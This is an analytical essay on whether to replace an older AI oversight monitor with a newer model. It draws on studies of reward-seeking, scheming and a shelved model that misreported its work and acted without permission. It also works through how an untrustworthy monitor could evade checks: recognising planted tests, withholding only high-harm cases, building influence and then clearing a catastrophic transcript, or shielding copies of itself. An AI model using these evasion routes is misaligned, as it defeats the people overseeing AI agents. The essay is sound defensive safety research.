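A model can also learn in training to aim for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper counts monitors in deployment as graders. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

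To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or take them as a sign that it was being tested.

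They applied this method to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
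| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on harmless matters, such as which style of loop to use, although the trend varied between evaluations. In a separate test, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

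This is good evidence that training for capability can produce reward-seeking, but it does not show how common reward-seeking is in released models, which also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training will always remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what a grader wants will get a high reward, so the training has nothing to correct.

A reward-seeking monitor would flag what it expects reviewers to call bad. Reviewers would recognize a deleted database as bad, but they may not recognize well-hidden sabotage. If B flags the sabotage and the reviewer doesn't understand it, the reviewer will label the flag a false alarm. If B gives it a low score and no other monitor flags it, reviewers will probably never open the transcript, and the case won't count against B. A developer who judges B only by its labelled cases would therefore rate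 it higher for giving the sabotage a low score than for flagging it.

### A more capable model that was less honest

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that honesty can decline from one model to the next while ability improves. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that the model, planned for release in October, was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

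The first fault is more worrying in a monitor, whose job is to report accurately what happened. However, the tests measured the model's honesty about its own actions, and it might have been more accurate about another model's. The second fault matters less for a monitor that only reads a transcript and returns a number, but it would matter for an investigative agent like the one in layer 2 of OpenAI's system, if that agent can run tools.

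The episode is also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's tests detected the decline and the company acted on it. But deciding not to release a model to customers doesn't settle whether the company may use it internally. Developers often build monitors from internal models, so they need to decide separately, and by a separate standard, which models may serve as monitors.

### The case for the newer monitor

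None of this shows that newer models are less trustworthy in general. Developers work on alignment between releases and within them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method for reducing scheming, which the company developed with Apollo Research. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, this training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested, which the researchers found lowers the rate of deception.

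Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* argues that capability makes models better at scheming. It also compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the version Anthropic released. When the researchers gave the models no goal or encouragement, the released version schemed half as often as the early one. When they pushed the models strongly towards a goal, the two versions did not differ significantly, and the released version still schemed more than any of the smaller Sonnet models. Even so, the comparison suggests that the last stages of training can make a model more trustworthy without making it less capable.

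An old, honest monitor is easier to fool, and a bad transcript does as much damage whether the monitor missed it honestly or let it through deliberately. Suppose the older monitor, A, is certainly honest and misses 4 of the week's 20 bad transcripts. The newer monitor, B, has a 95% chance of being honest and missing only 2, and a 5% chance of being so untrustworthy that it misses all 20. On average, B misses 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9. B is the better choice on this measure unless the chance that it is untrustworthy exceeds 11%. If stronger agents reduce A's recall to 60%, the threshold rises to 33%.

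This calculation gives all bad transcripts equal weight. Giving the worst cases more weight doesn't change the answer if A and B have the same recall on them as on the others, because B still has a lower chance of missing each one. It does change if the worst cases are unusually easy to see. Suppose an honest A catches 98% of catastrophic cases and an honest B catches 99%. A then misses 2%, while B misses 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. So the developer has more reason to keep A if it mainly fears blatant acts that any honest monitor would report, and more reason to prefer B if it mainly fears subtle sabotage.

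A's honesty is not certain either. In the running example, A has caught about 830 seriously bad transcripts in a year, so it does report at least some of them. But a monitor that withheld reports only in a few special circumstances could have the same record. A's best advantage is that older models seem to recognise tests less often, so the tests it has passed are better evidence of its honesty.

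### What "the monitors are trusted" would require

monika_j and Hobbhahn call AI monitors the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies. They list "the monitors are trusted" separately from the claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent, so good detection rates alone would not establish it. A related post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about any frontier model. Training did not give it an incentive to subvert its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, it never tried to while in use inside the company, and its reasoning would reveal an attempt. A monitor is itself a model, so these claims are a reasonable starting point for deciding whether to trust one.

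Evidence about B's training would include what its graders rewarded and whether B could have scored higher by pleasing them than by being accurate. Only the company that trained B has this evidence, so a developer that rents B has to rely on that company's account or on evaluators with access to its records.

The tests should evaluate B as a monitor. They could present the same transcript as the work of an unrelated model, a sibling model and B itself, and check that B gives it the same score each time. A good result from testing B as an agent would be weaker evidence, because a model that never sabotages its own tasks might still be lenient toward another model's sabotage.

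A newly released B may have worked inside the company as an agent, but it has no record there as a monitor. Such a record is the only kind of evidence that clearly favors A, and B can build one only by running as a monitor for some time.

Legible reasoning may matter more for a monitor than for an agent. Others can inspect an agent's commands and files, but a monitor may produce only a score and a short explanation, leaving little else to examine but its reasoning and internal activations. Switching to a newer monitor could weaken this evidence, as GPT-6 Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning suggests.

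The last two claims can also become circular. If A's monitoring of B is the developer's only evidence that B never withheld a report, then the developer's trust in B depends on its trust in A. People can avoid this by reading a sample of B's reasoning themselves, along with the transcripts B scored.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The claim that a monitor is trustworthy would be much easier to falsify than to verify. One clear case of B recognising sabotage in its reasoning but omitting it from its report would refute the claim, while no number of good reports would fully prove it.

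UK AISI considers today's oversight methods largely effective but expects the conditions they depend on to weaken. It bases these conclusions on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. Current methods work partly because models reason in readable text, can game tests only to a limited extent, and have internal states that people can partly interpret. UK AISI identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It also warns that some of this degradation could go unnoticed, because many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

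The experts disagreed about how much honeypots reveal. Honeypots are staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, and a planted case gives a dishonest monitor much the same chance. They also disagreed about whether models would move to reasoning in hidden internal states, which would remove one of the best ways of checking a monitor. A developer can't settle these disputes, but it can measure how often each new monitor's output refers to being tested and check whether people can follow its reasoning. If B is worse than A on either measure, the developer will at least know that switching means losing some oversight.

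### What a record can prove

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses how much harm an untrustworthy expert can do to an online-learning system that weights experts by their records. The system has two experts. The honest one is right with a fixed probability μ on each case, independently of other cases. The malicious one knows every right answer and tries to maximise the system's total loss. The system uses multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights, and its loss on each case is the distance between its combined prediction and the right answer, from 0 to 1.

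An honest expert with accuracy μ has an average loss of 1 − μ. A malicious expert that has to fix all its predictions in advance can't push the system's long-run average loss above that. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) shows that a malicious expert can do more harm if it can adapt as it goes. The worst-case average loss is then greater than 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ². For an honest expert with an accuracy of 0.9, it is more than 0.1 and at most 0.19. If the experts start with equal weights and the system halves an expert's weight after each mistake, the formula for the lower limit gives 0.115.

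The fixed learning rate causes the problem. Bayraktar and colleagues also analyse an adaptive rule whose learning rate at case t is √(8 ln 2 / t), so it falls as cases accumulate. Under this rule, the worst long-run average loss is exactly 1 − μ, or 0.1 in the example. The proof uses a regret bound that holds whatever the malicious expert does. Over N cases, the system's total loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most

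2√(N ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8)

After 1,000 cases, this excess is at most about 38, so the expected average loss is at most 0.138. After 100,000 cases, the excess is at most about 373, and the expected average loss is at most 0.104.

This is a strong result of its kind because the system doesn't need to know which expert is malicious, and the malicious expert has every advantage except control of the rule. However, the developer needs at least one honest monitor in the pool and a correct label for every case. The result also covers only the average loss, which is a poor measure of safety when serious cases are rare.

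In the running example, missing all 20 seriously bad transcripts in a week would add at most 20 to the system's total loss, far less than the 373 that the bound allows over 100,000 cases. A single catastrophic miss would raise the week's average loss by at most 0.00001. A system could therefore meet the guarantee every week and still miss the most important transcript.

The rule also reacts only after a label reveals a mistake, which is too late if B misses one irreversible disaster. It works better for small, repeated mistakes. If B gives low scores to a hundred slightly harmful transcripts, the system can reduce B's weight after the first few and avoid most of the later losses.

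The developer could look at B's record on catastrophic cases alone, but this record would be very short. Suppose one such case occurs each quarter and B reports all four in a year. The developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that B misses no more than 53% of such cases. Even that assumes the next case will be like the first four. A monitor that was honest about most disasters but protected copies of itself could have a perfect record until a copy caused one.

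### What thirty planted cases can prove

Planted cases can supply a longer record, but the record's value depends on whether B can recognise them. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that B is untrustworthy, then gives B 30 planted cases so easy that an honest monitor would always flag them. An untrustworthy B has a 10% chance of failing to flag each case, independently of the others. B flags all 30.

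An honest monitor was certain to do this. An untrustworthy one had a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is untrustworthy is now

(0.05 × 0.042) / (0.05 × 0.042 + 0.95 × 1)

or about 0.2%. If B recognises every planted case and behaves well on it, an untrustworthy B is also certain to flag all 30. The 0.042 becomes 1, and the probability stays at 5%, however many such cases the developer adds.

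Between these extremes, an untrustworthy B recognises some of the planted cases and behaves well on those, but still has a 10% chance of failing each of the others:

| Share of planted cases B recognises | Probability that B is untrustworthy after 30 passes | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 1.1% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

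If B recognises half the cases as tests, the developer can compensate by using more cases. But even 300 passes are weak evidence if B recognises 99% of them, and making the cases more realistic would be better than adding more.

The developer usually won't know which row applies. If it thinks an untrustworthy B is equally likely to recognise every planted case or none, the probability that B is untrustworthy is about 2.7% after 30 passes, and more cases of the same kind cannot bring it below about 2.6%. Nearly all of that remaining probability comes from the possibility that B is untrustworthy and recognises the planted cases.

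The planted cases also need to be easy if they are to test honesty, although hard ones are better for measuring ability. Suppose an honest B flags 90% of the cases because some are hard to see, and an untrustworthy B deliberately leaves out a tenth of the cases it notices, so it flags 81%. If B flags 27 of 30, the probability that it is untrustworthy falls only from 5% to about 2%, because either kind of monitor could easily have missed three. With easy cases, even one miss is a serious warning. If an honest monitor would miss 1% of them and an untrustworthy one 10%, a single miss raises the probability from 5% to about 34%.

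The developer can also check whether B reported the most blatant real cases that people or other monitors have found. These cases avoid some of the problems with planted ones. If B scored them during shadow running, with the same prompt it would receive in live use, there were no staged details to recognise and no obvious way to detect that its score had no effect. This test takes longer than planting 30 cases in an afternoon, because in the running example there are at most 20 real cases a week, and few may be blatant enough.

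## Combining old and new monitors

Even after every test, a developer may think there is a small chance that B is untrustworthy. If it is, the harm it could do depends on the rule that turns A's and B's scores into alarms.

### Four rules

The simplest rules are to replace the old monitor A with the new monitor B, to raise an alarm if either monitor flags a transcript, to raise one only if both do, and to average their scores. Medical statisticians face the same choice with pairs of diagnostic tests. They call flagging on either test "believe the positive" and flagging only on both "believe the negative" (*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

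The "either" rule misses a bad transcript only when both monitors miss it. A misses 20% of bad transcripts and B misses 10%, so if their errors are independent, the rule misses 2%. Under the same assumption, the rule flags 1.99% of harmless transcripts (1 − 0.99²), because each monitor flags 1% of them. The last column assumes that B never flags a bad transcript.

| Rule | Bad transcripts caught, of 20 | False alarms a week | Caught if B fails |
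|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 16 (80%) | 1,000 | 16 |
| Replace A with B | 18 (90%) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flag if either flags | 19.6 (98%) | 1,990 | 16 |
| Flag only if both flag | 14.4 (72%) | 10 | 0 |
| Average equally, threshold 0.7 | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | 0 |

Averaging fails here because a low score from B can hide an alarm from A. If A gives a transcript 0.9 and B gives it 0, the average is 0.45 and nobody reviews the transcript. Even if A gave it a 1, the average would be only 0.5.

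Giving B a smaller weight means it cancels fewer of A's alarms. If B has weight w, a score of 0 from B cancels A's alarm on any transcript that A scores below 0.7/(1 − w), which is about 0.78 when w is 10%. If w is above 30%, B can cancel every alarm A raises, but B needs a weight of 70% to raise an alarm when A's score is 0. With a high threshold, averaging is therefore closer to the "both" rule than to the "either" rule.

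The problem arises partly because the developer chose the 0.7 threshold for A alone. Two monitors rarely give the same harmless transcript a high score, so the threshold for the average can usually be lower. At 0.4, scores of 0.9 and 0 would raise an alarm, though 0.75 and 0 still wouldn't. The developer can avoid the problem by flagging a transcript if A's score reaches its own threshold or the average reaches a separate one, so that B can add alarms but not remove any of A's.

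### When replacing A pays

Let p be the probability that B reports nothing that matters. Replacing A with B improves expected recall only if (1 − p) × 0.9 exceeds 0.8, so p must be below about 11%, the limit found earlier.

In general, the limit is one minus the ratio of A's recall to B's, so it is low when B is only a small upgrade. If B's recall is only 83%, the limit falls to 3.6%. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that B is untrustworthy should then keep A, even though B is probably the better monitor.

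This calculation assumes that an untrustworthy B withholds everything it would otherwise flag. If it withholds only a share s, the condition becomes p × s < 11%. A monitor that withholds one bad transcript in ten would therefore still beat A on average, even if the developer were certain it was doing so.

However, total silence is the easiest failure to detect, because a silent B would flag none of the 16 bad transcripts that A catches in the first week of shadow running. The failures that testing is likely to miss are selective, and for those the developer should let s stand for the share of harm in the cases B withholds instead of the share of cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1% of bad transcripts but 90% of the harm. If an untrustworthy B withholds only that kind, the limit on p is about 12%, almost the same as for total silence, but B's weekly record will look nearly perfect.

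### Shared errors, unequal costs and tired reviewers

Even when the monitors' errors are related, "either" catches at least as many bad transcripts as the better monitor alone, and "both" catches at most as many as the worse one. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two more limits that hold in this case. The false-positive rate of "either" is at most the sum of the two monitors' rates, and the recall of "both" is at least the sum of their recalls minus 1. So "either" catches 18 to 20 bad transcripts with 1,000 to 2,000 false alarms, and "both" catches 14 to 16 with at most 1,000.

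The number of false alarms is therefore much less certain than the number of catches. If A and B share 15 catches and 400 false alarms, as in the earlier labelling example, the "either" rule catches 19 with 1,600 false alarms. The "both" rule catches 15 with 400 false alarms, 40 times as many as expected if the two monitors' false alarms were independent.

Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested detectors alone and in combination on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 harmless messages. Four simple text-matching rules caught 130 attacks, and the language model Gemma 4 caught 419. If their errors had been independent, flagging every message that either one flagged would have caught about 440 attacks. But the rules also missed every attack that Gemma missed, so the combination still caught 419 and added 27 false alarms. Requiring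 both to agree reduced the catches to 130. Qwen3, a more cautious model, caught 217 attacks alone and 276 when combined with the text rules and a check on message patterns.

Qwen3's low flagging rate was due in large part to its thresholds. On a held-out half of the messages, new thresholds raised its recall from 40% to 69%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. Developers should therefore calibrate a new monitor before judging what it adds to an old one.

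Adding more monitors brings diminishing returns. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third helped little. Yang and colleagues also found that the size of a jury of models mattered less than how much its members' errors overlapped.

The best rule for an honest B depends on how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm. If errors are independent, "both" has the lowest total cost when a miss costs less than about 275 false alarms, replacement when it costs between about 275 and 620, and "either" when it costs more. The earlier examples counted a miss as 100 false alarms, which would favour "both". But if a review costs $10, 620 false alarms cost $6,200, a modest amount to pay to catch an agent that is about to wreck a production database.

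Some alarms also interrupt work, in addition to taking a reviewer's time. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that interrupt robots when they seem about to fail. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on detection and timing. But with robots that already performed well, it found no evidence that using any of the monitors had a lower cost than never intervening. Replacing the full stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. A developer whose monitors can pause an agent could similarly send B's alarms to a reviewer and let only A's pause the agent.

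The "either" rule also depends on reviewers handling nearly twice as many alarms. It catches 19.6 bad transcripts, while an honest B catches 18, so the rule loses its advantage if the extra work makes reviewers miss more than 8% of the bad transcripts they would otherwise recognise.

In breast screening, people sometimes reject correct alarms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested an AI system in place of the second of two human readers, using records from 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). When the AI and the first reader disagreed, other readers decided. They removed many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found only later. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of AI used as an independent reader, the change in the number of women called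 back ranged from −20% to +90%, depending partly on how disagreements were settled.

### The same number of alarms

Suppose the reviewers can handle only 1,000 false alarms a week and the monitors' errors are independent. The "either" rule then requires stricter thresholds, so that each monitor flags about 0.5% of harmless transcripts. The "both" rule allows much looser thresholds, so that each monitor can flag 10% of harmless transcripts. The figures below for each monitor's recall are invented.

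| Rule | A's recall | B's recall | Combined recall | If B never flags a bad transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 80% | Not used | 80% | 80% |
| Replace A with B | Not used | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Flag if either flags | 70% | 80% | 94% | 70% |
| Flag only if both flag | 95% | 98% | 93% | 0% |

If B is honest, "either" and "both" are now almost equally good, so the main difference is what happens if B fails. "Either" then has a recall of 70%, below A's usual 80%, because the developer raised A's threshold to offset B's false alarms. On these numbers, adding B in this way is better than keeping A alone if p is below 58%, whereas replacing A with B is better only if p is below 11%.

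This advantage depends on A and B catching different transcripts. If B catches everything A catches but raises different false alarms, "either" has a recall of only 80%, no better than A alone and worse than an honest B alone. If B is a direct successor to A, it may come close to this case.

Holding the number of alarms fixed can also change which monitor seems better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent failed but said it had succeeded. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a small text classifier found 72% of these false successes and the best language-model judge found 13%. Combining them with weights of 75% and 25% still improved the ranking of runs.

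Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the number of alarms isn't fixed. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. A majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges objected to raised this to 31%, while rejecting 4.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but also 16% of the valid feedback. Whether Gemini was better than the four-vote rule depends on how many false rejections a user can tolerate. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

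### Raising alarms and clearing them

Under the "either" rule, B can raise alarms but can't clear A's, while under the "both" rule it can clear A's alarms but can't raise any of its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German screening programme whose AI system had a version of each ability. The system could prompt a radiologist to look again at a suspicious scan, and it could tag a scan as normal, though radiologists still read the tagged scans.

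Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the system showed radiologists 2,233 prompts. They accepted 1,077 of them and found 204 cancers, or about one for every 11 prompts shown, although a second radiologist might have found some of these anyway. The system also tagged 59% of the scans as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of those for further discussion and found 20 cancers. If the tag had been final, the programme would have missed at least those 20, but radiologists would have had almost 155,000 fewer scans to read.

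A monitoring team may be tempted in the same way to let B clear A's alarms. Reviewers now open all 1,016 of them every week. With the overlaps from the labelling example, clearing the alarms B disagreed with would remove 600 false alarms and one bad transcript, so reviewers would have about 60% less to read. But a B that deliberately hid bad transcripts could clear all 16 that A had flagged.

Letting B clear A's alarms is more dangerous than letting B raise its own, but evidence about clearing takes less work to collect. Reviewers already label all of A's alarms, so the developer only has to record which ones B would have cleared, whereas evidence about B's own alarms requires about 600 extra reviews a week. After ten weeks, the developer would have about 160 bad transcripts to check. If B would have cleared none of them, the developer could say with 95% confidence that B clears fewer than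 2% of the bad transcripts that A flags. That result wouldn't establish that clearing is safe, because a monitor might behave differently once its verdicts count, and ten weeks may not include a single catastrophic case.

### Giving a newcomer power in steps

These differences suggest an order for giving B more power. The table assumes that B has a small share of the weighted score, since a large share would let B clear any alarm.

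| B's power | Evidence needed first | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Usable scores on a small sample | Frequent refusals or unreadable scores |
| Raising alarms | A threshold set on live traffic and good recall on planted cases | Two weeks in which B's extra alarms turn up nothing bad |
| Small share in the weighted score | Scores calibrated against A's and a labelled live record | A shift on the anchor set or a worse record than A's |
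| Clearing A's alarms | Weeks of recorded clearances and tests of trustworthiness | One serious case among the cleared alarms |
| Sole use | A good record of clearing, audits of unflagged traffic and evidence about B's training | A blatant miss or an unannounced change of model |

The two-week limit comes from the running example. Reviewers should find about three bad transcripts a week among B's extra alarms. If the number varies randomly around three, the chance of finding none in a week is 5%, and the chance of finding none two weeks in a row is 0.25%.

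Once B can clear alarms, reviewers should still open a random 10% of the ones it clears, or about 60 a week. If B cleared all 16 of A's catches, the sample would include at least one of them in about four weeks out of five. The other 14 or so would be missed in the meantime, so B has to be given this power late.

Shadow running can reveal problems that tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), it caught an average of 17 cases of policy drift and 8 of unstable retries per trial that isolated testing of the upgraded component had missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar experience with Google's mammography system in the NHS. The system had done well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when 12 sites ran it on 9,266 live cases without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old to require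 new thresholds.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes moving a monitor from shadow running to live use. The monitor looks for convincing but false content in an agent system's output. It runs simple checks and calls a language model when something looks wrong. On its first run, it misclassified repeated star ratings as filler text. Wu fixed this before it affected any scores or alerts, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

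Wu set the conditions for going live before reading the shadow results, because people who build a monitor want it to succeed. The monitor had to have no unfixed pattern of false alarms, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and either make one confirmed catch or go a period without alarms. The last option is lenient, since a monitor that never flags anything would satisfy it. The monitor raised no alarms in 12 recorded days of live use, so Wu reported its precision as undefined instead of perfect.

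Before the monitor was switched to live use, Wu found that the program that launched it never loaded the file containing the setting for live use, so turning it on would have had no effect. On the first live day, the verdicts still reached the system too late to change any scores, although the report was labelled as if they had. A developer who gives B a new power should plant a blatant case on the same day and trace it through to a reviewer.

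Wu could return to shadow running by changing one setting. A developer that has replaced A with B can switch back that easily only while A is available, so it should try to finish B's probation well before A's host retires A. To check B repeatedly, the developer could use the betting test in *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026). This test works on the same principle as the one for detecting a changed judge, but it compares two sources of output on the same inputs. It can show that B has begun to differ from A, but not which of them is right.

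### The influence limiter

Online learning can increase a new monitor's influence gradually instead of in steps. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007. Recommender systems use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like, so a seller can create fake raters to promote its products.

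The algorithm takes ratings in order and records how far each one moves the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether each move reduced or increased the error. It then limits each rater's next move so that it can't do more harm than the rater's net help so far plus a small starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with up to n fake raters therefore can't add more than c to the total error, however few of the other raters are honest.

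The same idea can limit B's effect on A's scores. Suppose we use squared loss, a starting allowance of 0.01, and an alarm threshold of 0.70, and that A gives a transcript 0.75 while B gives it 0. If the transcript is bad, A's loss is 0.0625, and the allowance lets B raise that loss to at most 0.0725. B can therefore lower the score only to about 0.73, which still sets off the alarm. Cancelling the alarm would take an allowance of more than 0.0275.

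B's allowance grows when B reduces the loss. Suppose A scores a bad transcript 0.50 and B scores it 0.90. At first B can raise the score only to 0.51, but this reduces the loss by 0.0098 and nearly doubles B's allowance. After seven such cases, B can raise the score to 0.90. If its starting allowance were 100 times smaller, it would need about seven more cases.

This delay means the algorithm discards some useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c), and that no equally robust method can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. The system needs many ratings to distinguish someone who knows something from someone who is guessing, and it must limit both until then. If an attacker can create unlimited fake raters, a robust system has to ignore everyone. A monitoring team should therefore give all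 the models from one company a single shared allowance, much as they might share an entry weight.

The guarantee is weaker for catastrophes. A rater that wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly, even if it plans to misuse that influence later. B could earn an allowance of 1 on leaked passwords and then use it to clear one catastrophic transcript, since the squared loss never exceeds 1. The developer could prevent this by not letting credit from ordinary cases count towards clearing severe ones. The algorithm also depends on the user's own rating to measure harm. If B clears an alarm and nobody opens the transcript, B's allowance stays the same, so the random reviews of cleared alarms are still necessary.

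### Champions and challengers

In finance, people often call the model in use the champion and a proposed replacement the challenger. The challenger runs alongside the champion and takes over only if it does better. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) tested this on models that forecast cryptocurrency markets. Over 48 weeks, a newly trained challenger replaced the champion only if its average log loss in a shadow trial was at least 0.0001 lower. This policy accepted 21.6% of challengers, avoided 414 replacements, and produced better forecasts than replacing the champion every time.

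The experiment always used the current, updated champion for comparison, not the version it started with. A monitoring team should likewise compare B with A's best current set-up, but the team has too few labels for a weekly schedule.

Banks also have official guidance on changing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, says that banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and considering the risk that several models share faulty assumptions. These principles also apply to vendors' models.

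All of this would suit AI monitors, but the guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank that uses a language model to monitor its agents has to set its own standard for replacing that model.

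Hospitals follow a similar practice without an agreed standard. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial that at first hid an AI system's results from clinicians. During this period, the hospital chose settings and prepared the safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe to use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that healthcare has no formal guidance for such silent trials and little evidence about how organisations retire old models.

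## When the monitored model adapts to its monitor

Every comparison of A and B so far has used the same transcripts for both. Ordinary regret does this too, because it counts the losses B would have had on the cases that arose while A was the monitor. This is fair only if the agents would have done the same things under either monitor. Otherwise, the developer can't tell from B's scores on A's transcripts how things would have gone under B.

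An agent can adapt to a monitor even if it has no goal of escaping oversight. When a real-time monitor blocks an action, the agent can try another route in the same session. An offline monitor gives the agent no such feedback, but its verdicts can still shape later agents, either through training or because developers keep revising an agent until it stops triggering alarms.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in this situation. Their "adversary" is whatever determines the losses, and it need not be hostile. Let Xₜ be the monitor in charge in round t, and let the loss fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) depend on every monitor used so far. Ordinary regret against a monitor y is

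E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

where E is the average over any random choices the developer makes. The second term describes something that could never happen. In every round, the agents react to the monitors that were really in charge, while y somehow does the scoring. Policy regret instead uses the loss from having had y in charge all along:

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

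If the agents don't react to the monitor, the two definitions agree. If they do, the difference can be very large.

Suppose some agents discover in the first week that they finish faster with logging switched off. Monitor A does not flag this and monitor B would have, but the two otherwise perform equally well, and each misses 2 bad transcripts that week. Because A is the one being used, nobody corrects the habit, and it spreads to all the agents. From the second week on, the logs record so little that either monitor would miss 12 bad transcripts a week. If B had been used from the start, the habit would have died out and the misses would have stayed at 2 a week.

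| Over 50 weeks | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|
| A in charge | 590 |
| B scoring the transcripts produced under A | 590 |
| B in charge from the start | 100 |

The ordinary regret against B is zero, and the policy regret is 490. Shadow-running B would not have revealed the problem, because B is no better than A on these transcripts. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can even achieve low regret by making its competitors score badly. A monitor that drives agents into habits no monitor can see through would have low ordinary regret for this reason.

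The error can also favour the new monitor. B may catch 18 of 20 bad transcripts in shadow running partly because the agents have adapted to A and not to B. Once B has been in charge for a while, it could catch only 16, the same number as A. A developer who switches to each new monitor because of its shadow results might then see an improvement at every switch but no lasting gain.

### What an algorithm can guarantee

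No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with a case much like the logging example. Any algorithm must make its first choice before it has learned anything, and with two monitors it picks one of them, say A, with probability at least ½. Suppose the agents misbehave in every later round if A came first, and never if B came first. Over T rounds the algorithm loses about T/2 or more on average, while using B throughout would have incurred no loss. The algorithm can't recover, and its ordinary regret is again zero, because the loss doesn't depend on anything it does after the first round.

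A predictable rule for choosing monitors can also be a weakness. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for problems in which the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. With two options, EXP3 ends up choosing each half the time and losing about ½ per round, whereas always choosing the same option would have brought the average loss towards zero. An agent that could predict the developer's weighting rule might similarly evade whichever monitor the rule currently favoured.

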